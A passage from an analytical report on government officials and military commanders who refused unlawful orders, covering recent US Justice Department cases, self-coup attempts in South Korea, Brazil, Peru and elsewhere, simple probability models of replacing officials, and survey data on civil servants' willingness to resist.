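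The White House said Yates had refused to enforce a legal order, which the Office of Legal Counsel had approved. Jack Goldsmith, who had been prepared to resign over the surveillance programme in 2004, also criticised her. He argued that she had not claimed the order was indefensible, and that the Justice Department normally defends a president's actions if it can find reasonable arguments for them.

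Judges blocked the travel ban within a week, and Trump replaced it twice with revised versions. The Supreme Court upheld the third version in 2018, by five votes to four. Yates's refusal delayed the department's defence of the order by a few hours, so it too is coded as "carried out by others". Judges were already hearing challenges before she acted, and they probably would have blocked the first version whoever ran the department.

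### Sandy and the aid to Ukraine

A leader can also leave an official in place and give the task to someone else. In the summer of 2019, Trump held back $391 million in security aid that Congress had approved for Ukraine. Mark Sandy, a career official at the Office of Management and Budget, normally signed the documents that controlled when the Pentagon could spend its share. He asked whether a hold would break the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which restricts a president's power to withhold money Congress has approved.

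On 25 July, after consulting the office's lawyers, Sandy signed a short hold. Michael Duffey, the political appointee above him, then took over the signing and extended the hold several times. Sandy told House investigators that he knew of no earlier case of an appointee doing this work. He had not refused to sign anything when his superiors removed him from the process.

The budget office argued that it had only paused the spending while the president settled his policy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, rejected this argument in January 2020 and found that the budget office had broken the 1974 act by withholding the Pentagon's money for policy reasons.

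Trump released the aid on 11 September 2019, after he learned of a whistleblower's complaint and House committees opened an inquiry. By then the Pentagon could not spend all of its share before the fiscal year ended, so Congress had to extend the deadline. Sandy's objection is best coded as "carried out by others", because Duffey kept the hold in place for weeks. Newspapers did not report the switch from Sandy to Duffey until October, whereas Yates's dismissal was public within minutes.

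### Sassoon and the Adams case

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Mayor Eric Adams of New York with bribery and soliciting illegal foreign donations in September 2024. On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, told Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, to have the case dismissed. Bove wrote that the department had not assessed the strength of the evidence. He objected that the case was distracting Adams from helping with immigration enforcement and that its timing looked political. He wanted a dismissal "without prejudice", which would let the government bring the charges again.

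Sassoon was a conservative whom the new administration had put in the post three weeks earlier. She told Attorney General Pam Bondi that she could not make the request in good faith, because Adams's lawyers had in effect offered his help on immigration in exchange for the dismissal. Bove and Adams's lawyers denied any such exchange. Sassoon resigned on 13 February, and Bove moved the case to the department's Public Integrity Section in Washington. Its leaders and several colleagues resigned too.

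By the next day seven prosecutors had left. Bove told the section's remaining lawyers to find someone to sign the request, and Edward Sullivan, a veteran prosecutor, agreed to sign, reportedly to protect his colleagues' jobs. The department filed the request that evening, four days after Bove's first instruction.

The government argued that the executive branch decides whom to prosecute, and that a judge has almost no power to refuse a dismissal. Judge Dale Ho accepted in April 2025 that he could not force the department to continue. But he dismissed the charges with prejudice, which barred the government from reviving them, because he did not want the mayor's freedom to seem to depend on how well he cooperated. Ho wrote that everything about the arrangement "smacks of a bargain", but he did not rule that Bove's order was illegal.

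Other officials carried out the order to drop the case, but Judge Ho barred prosecutors from refiling the charges, so the administration could not use the threat of renewed charges as leverage over Adams. The resignation letters had given Ho a detailed account of how the request for dismissal came about. Without them, he would have seen two parties in agreement and had little reason to doubt either.

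### The Comey and James indictments

In eastern Virginia, the administration wanted to prosecute James Comey, the former FBI director, and Letitia James, the New York attorney general, who had won a civil fraud case against Trump. Erik Siebert, the US attorney there, told senior officials he doubted that charges were viable, according to press reports cited in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2025). Siebert resigned on 19 September 2025, hours after Trump told reporters he wanted him out. Trump said the next day that he had fired Siebert, and he publicly pressed Attorney General Pam Bondi to act against Comey and James.

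On 22 September Bondi appointed Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide who had never been a prosecutor. Three days later, with less than a week left before the five-year deadline for the charge, Halligan obtained an indictment accusing Comey of lying to Congress in September 2020. On 9 October she obtained another, accusing James of misrepresenting how she would use a house in order to get a cheaper mortgage. Halligan alone presented the James case to the grand jury and signed the indictment. Both defendants pleaded not guilty.

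Judge Cameron Currie threw out both indictments on 24 November 2025 because Halligan's appointment was unlawful. When a US attorney's post is vacant, the attorney general can fill it for 120 days. If the Senate has not confirmed anyone by then, the district's judges choose the next interim appointee. Siebert's 120 days had ended in May, and the judges had kept him on. Currie held that they therefore also had the power to choose his successor.

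The government argued that the statute let Bondi make as many 120-day appointments as she liked, provided that the Senate had not rejected the person. Currie answered that this reading would let an administration avoid Senate confirmation forever. She also cited a 1986 memorandum in which Samuel Alito, then a Justice Department lawyer and now a Supreme Court justice, had read the law as she did.

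Bondi had tried to fix the problem on 31 October by giving Halligan a second title, backdated to 22 September, and approving her actions in the grand jury proceedings. The government also argued that the grand jury's decision to indict made any mistake harmless. Currie rejected all of this. She wrote that if later approval were enough, the government could send any private citizen into a grand jury room. She had also questioned how Bondi could have reviewed the Comey proceedings by 31 October, when the government did not yet have the full transcript.

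The government may have lost both cases because Halligan acted alone. Courts often excuse a faulty signature on an indictment, but Currie distinguished those rulings because Halligan had also conducted the grand jury proceeding by herself. The charges might have survived if a properly appointed assistant had worked beside her. Career prosecutors in the office had reportedly advised against charging Comey, and their absence from the grand jury room may have mattered more than Siebert's refusal.

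Currie's ruling left the government free to charge James again. Other prosecutors tried twice in December 2025, and both grand juries declined to indict her. Comey's case is harder to revive because the original deadline for charging him has passed.

The department appealed, and the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, heard the case on 15 September 2026. The government's lawyer, Henry Whitaker, called the problem with the appointment an "error in the title" that did not justify dismissal (Naham 2026, *Appeals court mentions Judge Cannon as Trump DOJ tries to revive Comey*). Two of the three judges seemed to think the appointment had invalidated the cases, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

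Siebert's refusal is coded as "carried out by others" because Halligan obtained the charges he would not seek. Judge Currie then stopped the prosecutions, finding that Halligan's appointment and everything Halligan did under it were unlawful. Currie did not decide whether Trump's demand for charges was itself illegal.

### The Florida "grand conspiracy" inquiry

In southern Florida, some of the administration's replacements appear to have refused too. Prosecutors there have been trying to show that several investigations of Trump since 2016 were part of one conspiracy by his opponents, among them Comey and John Brennan, a former CIA director. In *The Grand Conspiracy’s Grand Collapse*, a column strongly critical of the inquiry, Litman (2026) says that two newly hired prosecutors in Miami reportedly quit in late 2025 rather than join it.

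In April 2026 the department took Maria Medetis Long, a career national security prosecutor, off the team after she raised concerns about the investigation of Brennan. Her successor, Joe diGenova, was an 81-year-old former prosecutor who believed in the conspiracy and had complained about the lack of indictments. He had left by 10 September without charging anyone (ABC News, *Trump's 'grand conspiracy' probe presses on with subpoenas*, 2026).

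As he left, diGenova told a newspaper that anyone who wanted charges without evidence had "an ethical problem". He later said the remark had been taken out of context, and that there was plenty of evidence but the work needed more time. He may have refused to bring charges he could not support, or he may only have disagreed with his superiors about speed. The administration was also frustrated with how he managed the case, so it is unclear how voluntary his departure was.

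Kurt Olsen, a former Trump campaign lawyer working on the inquiry, left some weeks later. On 6 November Todd Blanche, who had become attorney general after Trump dismissed Bondi that spring, announced that Jason Reding Quiñones, the US attorney for the district, had resigned (ABC News, *US attorney tasked with leading 'grand conspiracy' probe into Trump's foes resigns*, 2026). *Trump's "Grand Conspiracy" Probe Rocked by Another Resignation* (Aronberg, 2026) cites an ABC report that department leaders had privately criticised his lack of progress, which makes him a doubtful example of refusal too.

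Litman notes that by 20 November the inquiry had produced no charges alleging the conspiracy. Most of the events of 2016 are too old to prosecute under the usual five-year limit. Prosecutors have tried to get around this by extending the alleged conspiracy to include the FBI's 2022 search of Trump's Florida home and Brennan's 2023 testimony to Congress. No court has ruled the inquiry unlawful. Klasfeld (2026) reports in *John Brennan launches his 'grand conspiracy' counteroffensive* that Brennan expects a vindictive prosecution and sued in July to make the government preserve evidence of one.

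Medetis Long's objection can be coded as "carried out by others", because the inquiry continued without her. It is too early to code the inquiry as a whole. Even if it ends without charges, weak evidence and expired deadlines may explain the result better than anyone's refusal.

### How replacements change the odds

Suppose an unlawful order needs ten officials, each with a 65% chance of complying, the rate of full obedience in Milgram's first experiment. The chance that all ten comply is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1%. Refusal would then almost always stop the order, but only if the leader could not replace the officials who refused.

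If each post has one available successor, a post blocks the order only if both people refuse, which has a probability of 0.35², or about 12%. Each post therefore has about an 88% chance of complying, and the chance that all ten comply is about 27%. With *r* successors for each post, the chance that all ten comply is (1 − 0.35^(r+1))^10.

| Successors available for each post | Chance that a given post complies | Chance that all ten comply |
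|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 1% |
| One | 88% | 27% |
| Two | 96% | 65% |
| Three | 98.5% | 86% |

A leader who could appoint an unlimited number of replacements would always succeed eventually, after replacing between five and six people on average. If he replaced them one at a time and each change took two weeks, this would take about 11 weeks. The delay might not matter early in a four-year term, but it would have defeated a plan that had to work between a November election and the January count of electoral votes.

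These figures assume that each person decides independently, with the same chance of complying. But leaders try to pick successors who will comply. Trump chose Halligan because he expected her to act, and Jackson knew Taney's opinion of the bank. If the original officials comply 65% of the time but a hand-picked successor does so 90% of the time, one successor per post gives the leader a 70% chance of success, which is higher than with two ordinary successors per post.

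Officials also watch what happens to one another. The lawyers in the Public Integrity Section had seen seven colleagues leave before one of those remaining agreed to sign. Dismissals can frighten others into complying, or persuade them that the order must be very bad if so many people would rather lose their jobs.

Officials' decisions also depend on how blatantly unlawful the order is, which is the same for all of them. Suppose 95% of officials would comply with half of all unlawful orders, because those look harmless, and only 35% would comply with the other half, which are blatant. Average compliance is still 65%. But without replacements, all ten officials now comply about 30% of the time instead of 1%, because nearly everyone goes along with the harmless-looking orders. With two successors available per post, the order gets through all ten posts 52% of the time instead of 65%, because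 successors tend to object to the same blatant orders as the people they replace. Under this assumption, refusal protects less against disguised illegality than the simple calculation implies, but replacing officials is a less reliable way to carry out a blatantly unlawful order.

The calculation also treats the ten jobs as equally easy to fill. A president can name an acting attorney general in an evening, but finding ten experienced prosecutors who know a complicated case could take months. If the case is weak, he might never find them.

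### Departures from the Justice Department

Bondi told the department's lawyers in February 2025 that anyone who declined to sign a brief or appear in court because of personal disagreement could face discipline or dismissal. That October the department fired a prosecutor who had refused to pursue Trump's opponents, according to Techdirt's *DOJ Purge Continues With Firing Of Prosecutor* (2025), a commentary hostile to the administration. More prosecutors left in January 2026 after the department wanted them to investigate Renée Good instead of the immigration agent who had killed her, according to Techdirt's *Prosecutors Flee DOJ After Being Told To Investigate The Murdered Woman* (2026). *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases* (Goudsward, 2026) reports that the Comey and James prosecutions also caused upheaval inside the department.

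Far more people left the department overall. Justice Connection, a support group founded by former employees, estimated in late 2025 that about 5,500 people had left that year. Reuters found in July 2025 that 69 of the roughly 110 lawyers in the branch that defends presidential policies in court had left since Trump's election or were about to. These figures include departures that had nothing to do with refusing unlawful orders. The department has more than 100,000 employees, many of whom leave in any year, and others took buyouts or disliked policies that were lawful.

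Such departures probably make refusal less common among the people who remain, because those most troubled by their orders are the most likely to leave. The German purge of 1933 suggests that a leader does not have to remove many people to have this effect. But German officials mostly administered decrees that the courts would enforce, whereas the Justice Department has to persuade judges and jurors. When its experienced lawyers leave, the remaining staff is more compliant but may lose more cases.

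### Weaker job protection

Career officials have also become easier to dismiss. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment rules, completed a rule creating a job category called Schedule Policy/Career. The president can move career posts that influence policy into this category, and the people in those posts lose their right to appeal dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The office expected the rule to affect about 50,000 posts, roughly 2% of the federal workforce.

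The administration argues that voters elect a president to carry out his policies, and that unelected staff should not be able to obstruct them and keep their jobs. The rule forbids dismissals based on party loyalty. However, when an official refuses an order because he believes it is unlawful, his superior will often think he is obstructing policy, and under the new rule no independent board decides which of them is right.

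Officials who keep their appeal rights may find the appeals process slow. The board lacked enough members to decide cases for several months in 2025, and the *Slaughter* ruling has since weakened its independence. Some employees have won in court instead. In *Maurene Comey*, the lawyer Mitch Jackson (2026) reports that on 26 October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman found that the department had broken civil service law by firing Maurene Comey, a Manhattan prosecutor and James Comey's daughter.

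Furman ordered her reinstatement, but only as a formality. She had been out of the office for over a year and had taken a job in private practice, so her back pay and benefits stopped at December 2025. A remedy like this compensates the official but does not return her to a job where she could refuse orders. It may still encourage others to refuse, since they can now expect to recover some of their lost salary.

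In another case, a divided Fourth Circuit panel upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let a group of fired officers appeal, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The officers were fired over diversity-related assignments, and neither they nor Maurene Comey were dismissed for refusing an order. Both cases therefore concern the protection that a refusing official would need, but don't test it directly.

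### What replacement costs a leader

The most obvious drawback of replacing an official who refuses is delay, though the delay has usually been short. It matters more when the leader is near a deadline. Halligan had only three days to learn the Comey case and present it. If Siebert had kept his post for another two weeks while raising doubts, the deadline for charging Comey would have passed.

Leaders in a hurry are also more likely to skip the normal way of filling a post, and courts can then undo the successor's work. This happened with Halligan and also with John Sarcone, the top federal prosecutor in northern New York. In August 2026 an appeals court found that Sarcone had been serving unlawfully when he subpoenaed Letitia James (CBS News, *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed*, 2026). His investigations of her could not go ahead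 as a result, according to Hausmann's *Acting U.S. attorney was serving illegally when he subpoenaed Letitia James* (2026).

Appointment rules are a weaker safeguard against actions that take effect at once, such as a payment or a deportation flight, than against prosecutions, which take months. A judge can void a subpoena or an indictment before it has done most of its damage, but Taney's order on the bank deposits had already taken effect by the time the Senate rejected him. Even so, James, whose case never reached trial, spent more than six weeks under indictment and had to pay lawyers.

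Publicity can hurt a leader more than delay, as Nixon discovered, but its effect depends on who is watching. Sassoon's resignation led the news for days and did not change Bove's mind. Trump had announced that he wanted Siebert gone and why, which suggests that he did not expect it to hurt him much. The defence can also use the publicity. Brennan's lawyer has cited the turmoil in the Florida inquiry, and a prosecutor who resigns over weak evidence gives the next defendant an argument.

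### When a willing successor is enough

| Official | How soon someone else acted | Who could still obstruct the action |
|---|---|---|
| Duane, 1833 | Within days | Congress, after the change had begun |
| Yates, 2017 | The same night | Judges, who blocked the first travel ban |
| Sandy, 2019 | Within two weeks | Congress and its auditors |
| Sassoon, 2025 | The next day | A judge, who had little power to refuse |
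| Siebert, 2025 | Six days to the first indictment | Judges, grand jurors and trial jurors |
| Medetis Long, 2026 | Within days | Grand jurors and judges, once prosecutors propose charges |

Replacing an official works best when the successor's signature completes the action. Taney and Duffey needed nobody else's agreement, and by the time Congress responded, the deposits had moved and the aid was late. Sullivan needed a judge's approval, but judges cannot run a prosecution that the government has abandoned, so a president can use a successor much more reliably to end a case than to win one.

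To win a case, the successor has to convince people whom the president cannot replace. Halligan obtained indictments from two grand juries, but later prosecutors failed to obtain them from two others. DiGenova had a strong incentive to bring charges but brought none. The officials they replaced had mostly warned that the cases were weak, and dismissing those officials did not strengthen the evidence.

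It also matters how many people would leave with the official who refuses. In 2021, a joint threat to resign stopped Trump from promoting Jeffrey Clark. There was no such threat in the Adams case. The seven prosecutors left one after another, and Bove had no deadline and needed only one signature.

A president can avoid many of these difficulties by replacing officials who might refuse before he needs them for anything controversial. The Senate then has time to confirm their successors, and a dismissal in the first month of a term looks like an ordinary change of staff. Early replacement also leaves no refusal to record, because nobody has yet asked those officials to do anything unlawful.

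## Soldiers and commanders when leaders tried to seize power unlawfully

A self-coup is an attempt by a leader already in office to take or keep power by unlawful means. Self-coups are much easier to count than illegal audits, because a president who wants to close a parliament usually needs soldiers and has to act in public. Historians will record the attempt whether the army obeys or refuses, so self-coups come fairly close to offering a base rate.

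### Four counts of self-coups

Researchers disagree about how many self-coups (attempts by leaders to seize power unlawfully) there have been, mostly because they define the term differently. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, count only cases in which a chief executive illegally used or threatened force against another branch of government. The political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times, include attempts to overturn an election by pressuring officials. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, combined eight earlier datasets with his own research and found no consensus even about where and when self-coups had happened. Zhu, in a thesis at the University of Essex, counts attempts by leaders to outstay their terms, including by amending the constitution.

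| Count | Period | Attempts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues, dictatorships | 1951–2021 | 21 | 18 |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues, democracies | 1951–2021 | 9 | 4 |
| Chin and Wright, elected leaders only | Since 1945 | 46 | More than four in five |
| Zhu, all regimes | 1945–2023 | 83 | 64 |
| Goldsmith, all regimes | 1950–2022 | 147 | No rate in the abstract |

The two success rates for elected leaders are far apart. Four out of nine is 44%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. Chin and Wright's list also includes attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections, which may need little help from the army. Zhu's figure is the least useful for studying refusal, because 37 of the 83 cases were changes to let a leader run again. Such changes can be made lawfully, for example by a referendum on term limits, and then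 the officials who help have no unlawful order to refuse.

In the nine democratic cases, every leader who succeeded had military support, and every leader who failed lacked it, except Nayib Bukele of El Salvador. In 2020 Bukele entered the legislature with about 50 armed soldiers and police to demand approval of a loan, then backed down when the Supreme Court ruled against him. Chin and Wright are more cautious, saying that military support helps but does not always decide the outcome, and that most failures happen when both officers and party leaders desert the president.

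By Chin and Wright's figures, soldiers, officials, judges, politicians and crowds together defeated fewer than one self-coup in five. This rate does not show how an average army would respond, because leaders choose when to try, and a president who expects his generals to refuse may never give the order. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* makes the same argument about coups in general. They are rare and often succeed, which suggests that plotters wait until their chances are good.

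Some leaders also sound out their generals in private and give up. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers coups of every kind since 1945, lists 281 conspiracies among its 1,161 events, but this count includes only conspiracies that someone discovered.

### South Korea, 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m., and a decree issued that night banned all political activity. His opponents controlled the National Assembly, and the constitution lets a majority of its 300 members end martial law, so Yoon's plan depended on keeping legislators out of the chamber.

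Yoon had prepared the senior ranks. According to a 2025 report by the German research institute GIGA, he had put fellow alumni of his high school in key security posts, and during 2024 the commanders of the units involved had met secretly with the defence minister and sometimes with Yoon. Special forces and troops from the Capital Defence Command went to the Assembly, and intelligence units went to the election commission, which Yoon's supporters accused of fraud.

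In September 2026 a Seoul court convicted five commanders for their part in that night, as Choi (2026), in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*, reports.

| Commander | What the court found | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung, counterintelligence | Helped to plan martial law; his notes covered the arrest of 14 people | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo, Capital Defence Command | Planned a blockade of the Assembly; passed on an order to drag lawmakers out | 15 years |
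| Moon Sang-ho, military intelligence | Planned to detain election staff and seize servers | 12 years |
| Park An-su, army chief of staff | Issued the decree and asked the police to close the Assembly | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-keun, special forces | Led the effort to stop the vote; later cooperated with investigators | 9 years |

None of these five men refused to deploy his forces. The police complied too, and for a time kept everyone, including members, out of the Assembly. Park did limit the violence by forbidding the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds.

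Most of the officers who balked were one or two levels further down. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who oversaw operations at the Capital Defence Command, testified that he repeatedly withheld permission for the special forces' helicopters to enter restricted airspace because nobody would tell him their purpose. The helicopters arrived about 40 minutes late. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, whose troops were already at the Assembly, testified that Lee ordered him to pull lawmakers out. He asked Lee to reconsider, and told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly. Kim Hyung-ki, a special forces battalion commander, said he received a similar order and did not pass it on to his men. At the counterintelligence command, military lawyers objected to taking the election commission's servers without a warrant, and teams on their way to the commission dawdled.

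Kim Moon-sang's delay may have been the most useful, but it is the hardest to call a refusal. He was applying an airspace rule to a flight he did not understand, which is close to what Ingber calls "neutral friction", whereas Cho and Kim Hyung-ki knew exactly what their superiors wanted.

Lawmakers climbed fences to get in while citizens and parliamentary staff blocked the soldiers. Shortly after one in the morning, all 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

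The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It held that the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively, so the quick vote did not make Yoon's conduct less serious. The criminal court reasoned similarly about Lee. It gave him some credit for telling his men to go unarmed, but found that direct force was not used because field officers and soldiers acted passively and citizens resisted.

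The order to remove the lawmakers counts as "stopped", although the lawmakers and the crowd deserve at least as much credit as the officers. GIGA thinks a less amateurish attempt might have worked, and notes that much of the deployed force obeyed. At the election commission, no crowd stood in the way and troops took control of the buildings. They left without the servers, so that operation is closer to "delayed or narrowed".

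### The Korean trials in late 2026

A Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026 for leading an insurrection, after finding that he meant to paralyse the Assembly (Connor 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). It gave his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, 30 years and the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, 12. Prosecutors asked the appeals court for the death penalty, and its ruling is due on 26 January 2027 (Hong 2026, *그날 이후 '법정의 시간', 어디까지 왔나*).

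Yoon denies that he ordered anyone to seal the Assembly, drag out its members or arrest politicians. In his closing statement in November he said he had declared martial law to alert the public to a national crisis, and had always expected the Assembly to end it. His lawyers point out that courts have acquitted some of the officers who went to the Assembly and the election commission (Hong and Lee, 2026, *사형 구형받은 尹 "내란 아냐" 항변*).

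South Korea's Supreme Court has upheld a separate seven-year sentence against former President Yoon, imposed partly for using presidential guards to resist arrest (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). It has also confirmed his acquittal on a perjury charge (The Korea Times 2026, *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case*).

On 19 November 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court called the martial law unconstitutional and unlawful, but it overturned the 15-year sentence of the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, and ordered a retrial. According to The New Indian Express' *South Korea’s top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* (2026), the court upheld his conviction for what he did after the declaration but found too little evidence that he had intended to subvert the constitution when he proposed a cabinet meeting beforehand.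 Many of the remaining cases also depend on whether the defendant had that intent. A junior officer who obeys without knowing the plan may therefore face less legal risk than the general who sent him.

### Brazil, 2022

In Brazil, the refusals came from top commanders before any troops had moved. President Jair Bolsonaro narrowly lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. In December, he and his defence minister showed the heads of the armed forces drafts of a decree that would have imposed emergency powers and reopened the result.

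General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes of the army and Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior of the air force refused to take part. They later testified that the head of the navy, Almir Garnier, had offered Bolsonaro his forces, which Garnier denied. Baptista Júnior also recalled Freire Gomes telling Bolsonaro that he might have to arrest him, but Freire Gomes remembered only warning Bolsonaro about the legal consequences.

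Bolsonaro never signed the decree. He had replaced all three service chiefs in 2021 and could have dismissed both commanders, but he had only a few weeks left in office. His former running mate, General Walter Braga Netto, instead urged allies to attack the two men on social media. Neither commander told the public about the proposal at the time, and their testimony came out only in 2024.

In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel voted four to one to convict Bolsonaro of attempting a coup and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. It gave Garnier 24 years. The dissenting judge, Luiz Fux, argued that the court lacked jurisdiction and that talking about a decree was not an attempt. Bolsonaro said he had only discussed options that the constitution allowed.

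Brazil's federal police concluded that the plan to seize power failed because the army and air force would not join it. This case counts as "stopped", and few refusals on record look as decisive. However, *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (Grewal, 2024) cites reports that American pressure was what finally persuaded the generals to refuse.

### Two failures and two successes

| Case | What the armed forces did | What else happened | Result |
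|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1992 | Surrounded Congress with tanks | Polls showed strong support for President Fujimori | Congress closed; a pliant one replaced it |
| Guatemala, 1993 | Went along, then withdrew support | The Constitutional Court voided the decree; business leaders and foreign governments objected | President Serrano fell within about a week |
| Tunisia, 2021 | Blocked the entrance to parliament | Many Tunisians welcomed the move | President Saied rewrote the constitution |
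| Peru, 2022 | Announced that they would not support the president | Ministers resigned; Congress voted to remove him | Police arrested President Castillo the same day |

Grewal attributes such differences to the kind of army a president has. Tunisia's army had long been weak and neglected, and before the self-coup Saied gave it promotions, a leading role against Covid-19 and a seat in the cabinet. It also had a strong habit of obeying civilians. One Tunisian general told Grewal that calling the order unconstitutional would itself have been an intervention in politics. Armies with a history of intervening in politics, such as Guatemala's and Brazil's, were more willing to refuse a president.

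If Grewal is right, training soldiers to stay out of politics can make them more useful to a president who breaks the law. He suggests giving armies a way to ask a court or an independent lawyer whether an order is legal, so that officers can refuse without having to rely on their own political judgment.

The kind of army doesn't fully explain the results, because Peru appears in the table twice with different outcomes. Alberto Fujimori was popular in 1992 and had secured the generals' support before he acted. Pedro Castillo had hardly any allies when he announced the dissolution of Congress in 2022, hours before it was due to vote on his removal. In November 2025, a court sentenced Castillo to more than 11 years in prison for conspiracy to commit rebellion.

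### Civil servants against the Kapp Putsch

Civilian officials are less prominent in these cases than soldiers, but they helped defeat a coup in Germany in March 1920. Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, and General Walther von Lüttwitz took Berlin with a brigade of paramilitary troops that the government had tried to disband. Most senior generals refused to defend the government. Hans von Seeckt, one of the most influential, opposed having German soldiers fire on one another. The generals' refusal helped the usurpers, and the government fled the city.

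Kapp then could not run the country. Senior civil servants in the ministries refused his instructions, and the central bank would not pay out the money he demanded because nobody with the proper authority had signed for it. Meanwhile, the unions and the Social Democrats called a general strike that millions of workers joined. It shut down transport, power and newspapers in Berlin. Kapp gave up after four days.

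The strike probably mattered more than the officials' refusal to cooperate, because it would have crippled Berlin even if every clerk had reported for duty. But the officials denied Kapp money and the appearance of a functioning government. Resistance was weaker in the eastern provinces, where many officials and landowners sympathised with him.

Refusal was easier in the Kapp Putsch because it was an ordinary coup rather than a self-coup. Civil servants could refuse Kapp's orders and remain loyal to their lawful superiors, who were still issuing instructions. The German civil service resisted Hitler far less in 1933, after the president had appointed him chancellor. Officials who would refuse a usurper may still offer little protection against a leader who took office legally.

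### Did refusal cause the failures?

Generals may refuse because an attempt is already failing. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, that officers mainly try to side with the other officers because they dread fighting one another. Plotters therefore seize broadcasting stations to make it look as if they have already won. Officers who believe this join them, and their support makes the coup succeed.

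A simple calculation shows how much expectations could matter. Suppose a commander thinks the president will succeed with probability *p*. If he backs the president, he gains a reward worth *B* if the attempt succeeds and suffers a punishment costing *L* if it fails. If he refuses, he loses a career worth *C* if the president wins and nothing otherwise. A commander who cares only about himself should back the president when

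*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B* + *C*).

If a commander considers prison four times as bad as losing his career, and values the reward as much as the career, he would join only if he thought the attempt had more than a 4/6, or about 67%, chance of success. He would join at 80% and refuse at 44%, though the order is equally unlawful in both cases. His estimate also depends on the other commanders. One public refusal can lower several commanders' estimates below the threshold, much as most participants in one version of Milgram's experiment stopped after two fellow "teachers" refused to continue.

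The order of events helps show whether the military's refusal caused these attempts to fail or was a response to their failure. In Ecuador in 2005, the army abandoned President Lucio Gutiérrez only after Congress had voted to depose him for trying to remove the high court. Guatemala's army changed sides after the Constitutional Court had ruled and opposition had spread. Gambia's army chief stood by President Yahya Jammeh after his election defeat in 2016, then said he would not fight when troops from neighbouring countries prepared to enter. In all three cases, the refusal seems at least partly a response to failure. Castillo's position in 2022 was so weak that the army had little reason to risk anything for him.

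Pion-Berlin and colleagues also attribute Trump's failure in January 2021 to his lack of military backing. American generals had signalled for months that they would stay out of the election, but there is no evidence that he ordered them to stop the count. State officials, judges and the vice president had more direct chances to refuse him.

South Korea and Brazil are better evidence that refusal helped cause the attempts to fail. Cho held back his reinforcements before the Assembly had voted, while his commander was still pressing for action. The Brazilian commanders refused while the plan was still secret, so they could not yet tell from crowds or a court ruling that it would fail. But they knew that foreign governments had recognised Lula's victory and that Bolsonaro's term was about to end, which must have made the plan look less promising.

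A commander who refuses out of self-interest still takes soldiers away from the president, which can help to defeat him. But self-interest protects a country only while commanders expect the president to lose. Yoon's five generals and, if the Brazilian court was right, Admiral Garnier went along with attempts that collapsed, so some officers will back a leader even when his chances are poor.

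## Surveys and interviews with civil servants

Most of the evidence about the South Korean and Brazilian commanders comes from people whom investigators had a reason to question. Surveys can also reach officials who were never involved in a court case, including those who always obeyed orders. But most surveys ask what people would do, and the sensory deprivation experiment with Dutch students showed how unreliable such predictions are. Interviewers can ask what people have done, though they reach fewer officials and have to rely on what those officials remember.

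### What Brazilian officials said they would do

For *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (2021), Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues surveyed Brazilian federal officials in the summer of 2017. President Michel Temer had taken office after Congress impeached his elected predecessor, and a recording had just come out in which he appeared to take part in bribery. The researchers asked officials how often they would react in each of six ways if managers insisted on a policy the officials were convinced was against the public interest and could seriously harm society. About 1,700 officials answered.

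| Reaction | Would do this "often" or "always or almost always" |
|---|---|
| Try to convince managers to stop the policy | 64.3% |
| Privately try to convince colleagues not to carry it out | 38.3% |
| Quit rather than carry it out | 33.7% |
| Privately inform outside groups or the media | 30.4% |
| Privately disobey | 25.1% |
| Privately undermine the policy inside the agency | 24.4% |

Most officials said they would argue, but only a quarter said they would regularly disobey, even in secret. The survey's list of possible responses did not include openly refusing while staying in the job, so it does not measure how common that would be. The figure for quitting is also hard to interpret, because a person cannot quit the same job often. Only 15% of invited officials took part, and Schuster and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as typical of the whole civil service.

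Officials who thought they would be easy to dismiss, or whose work was closely supervised, were less willing than others to resist secretly, but about as willing to object or quit. If the same is true elsewhere, weakening job protection would reduce covert resistance more than open objection. An earlier US survey, which Schuster and colleagues discuss, found no clear effect of expected punishment, but under 4% of the officials contacted responded.

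Among people who would often quit, 79% would also try to change their managers' minds, compared with 56% of the rest. If the first group left without being replaced, the share willing to object would fall from 64% to 56%, and most of those willing to commit sabotage would be gone too.

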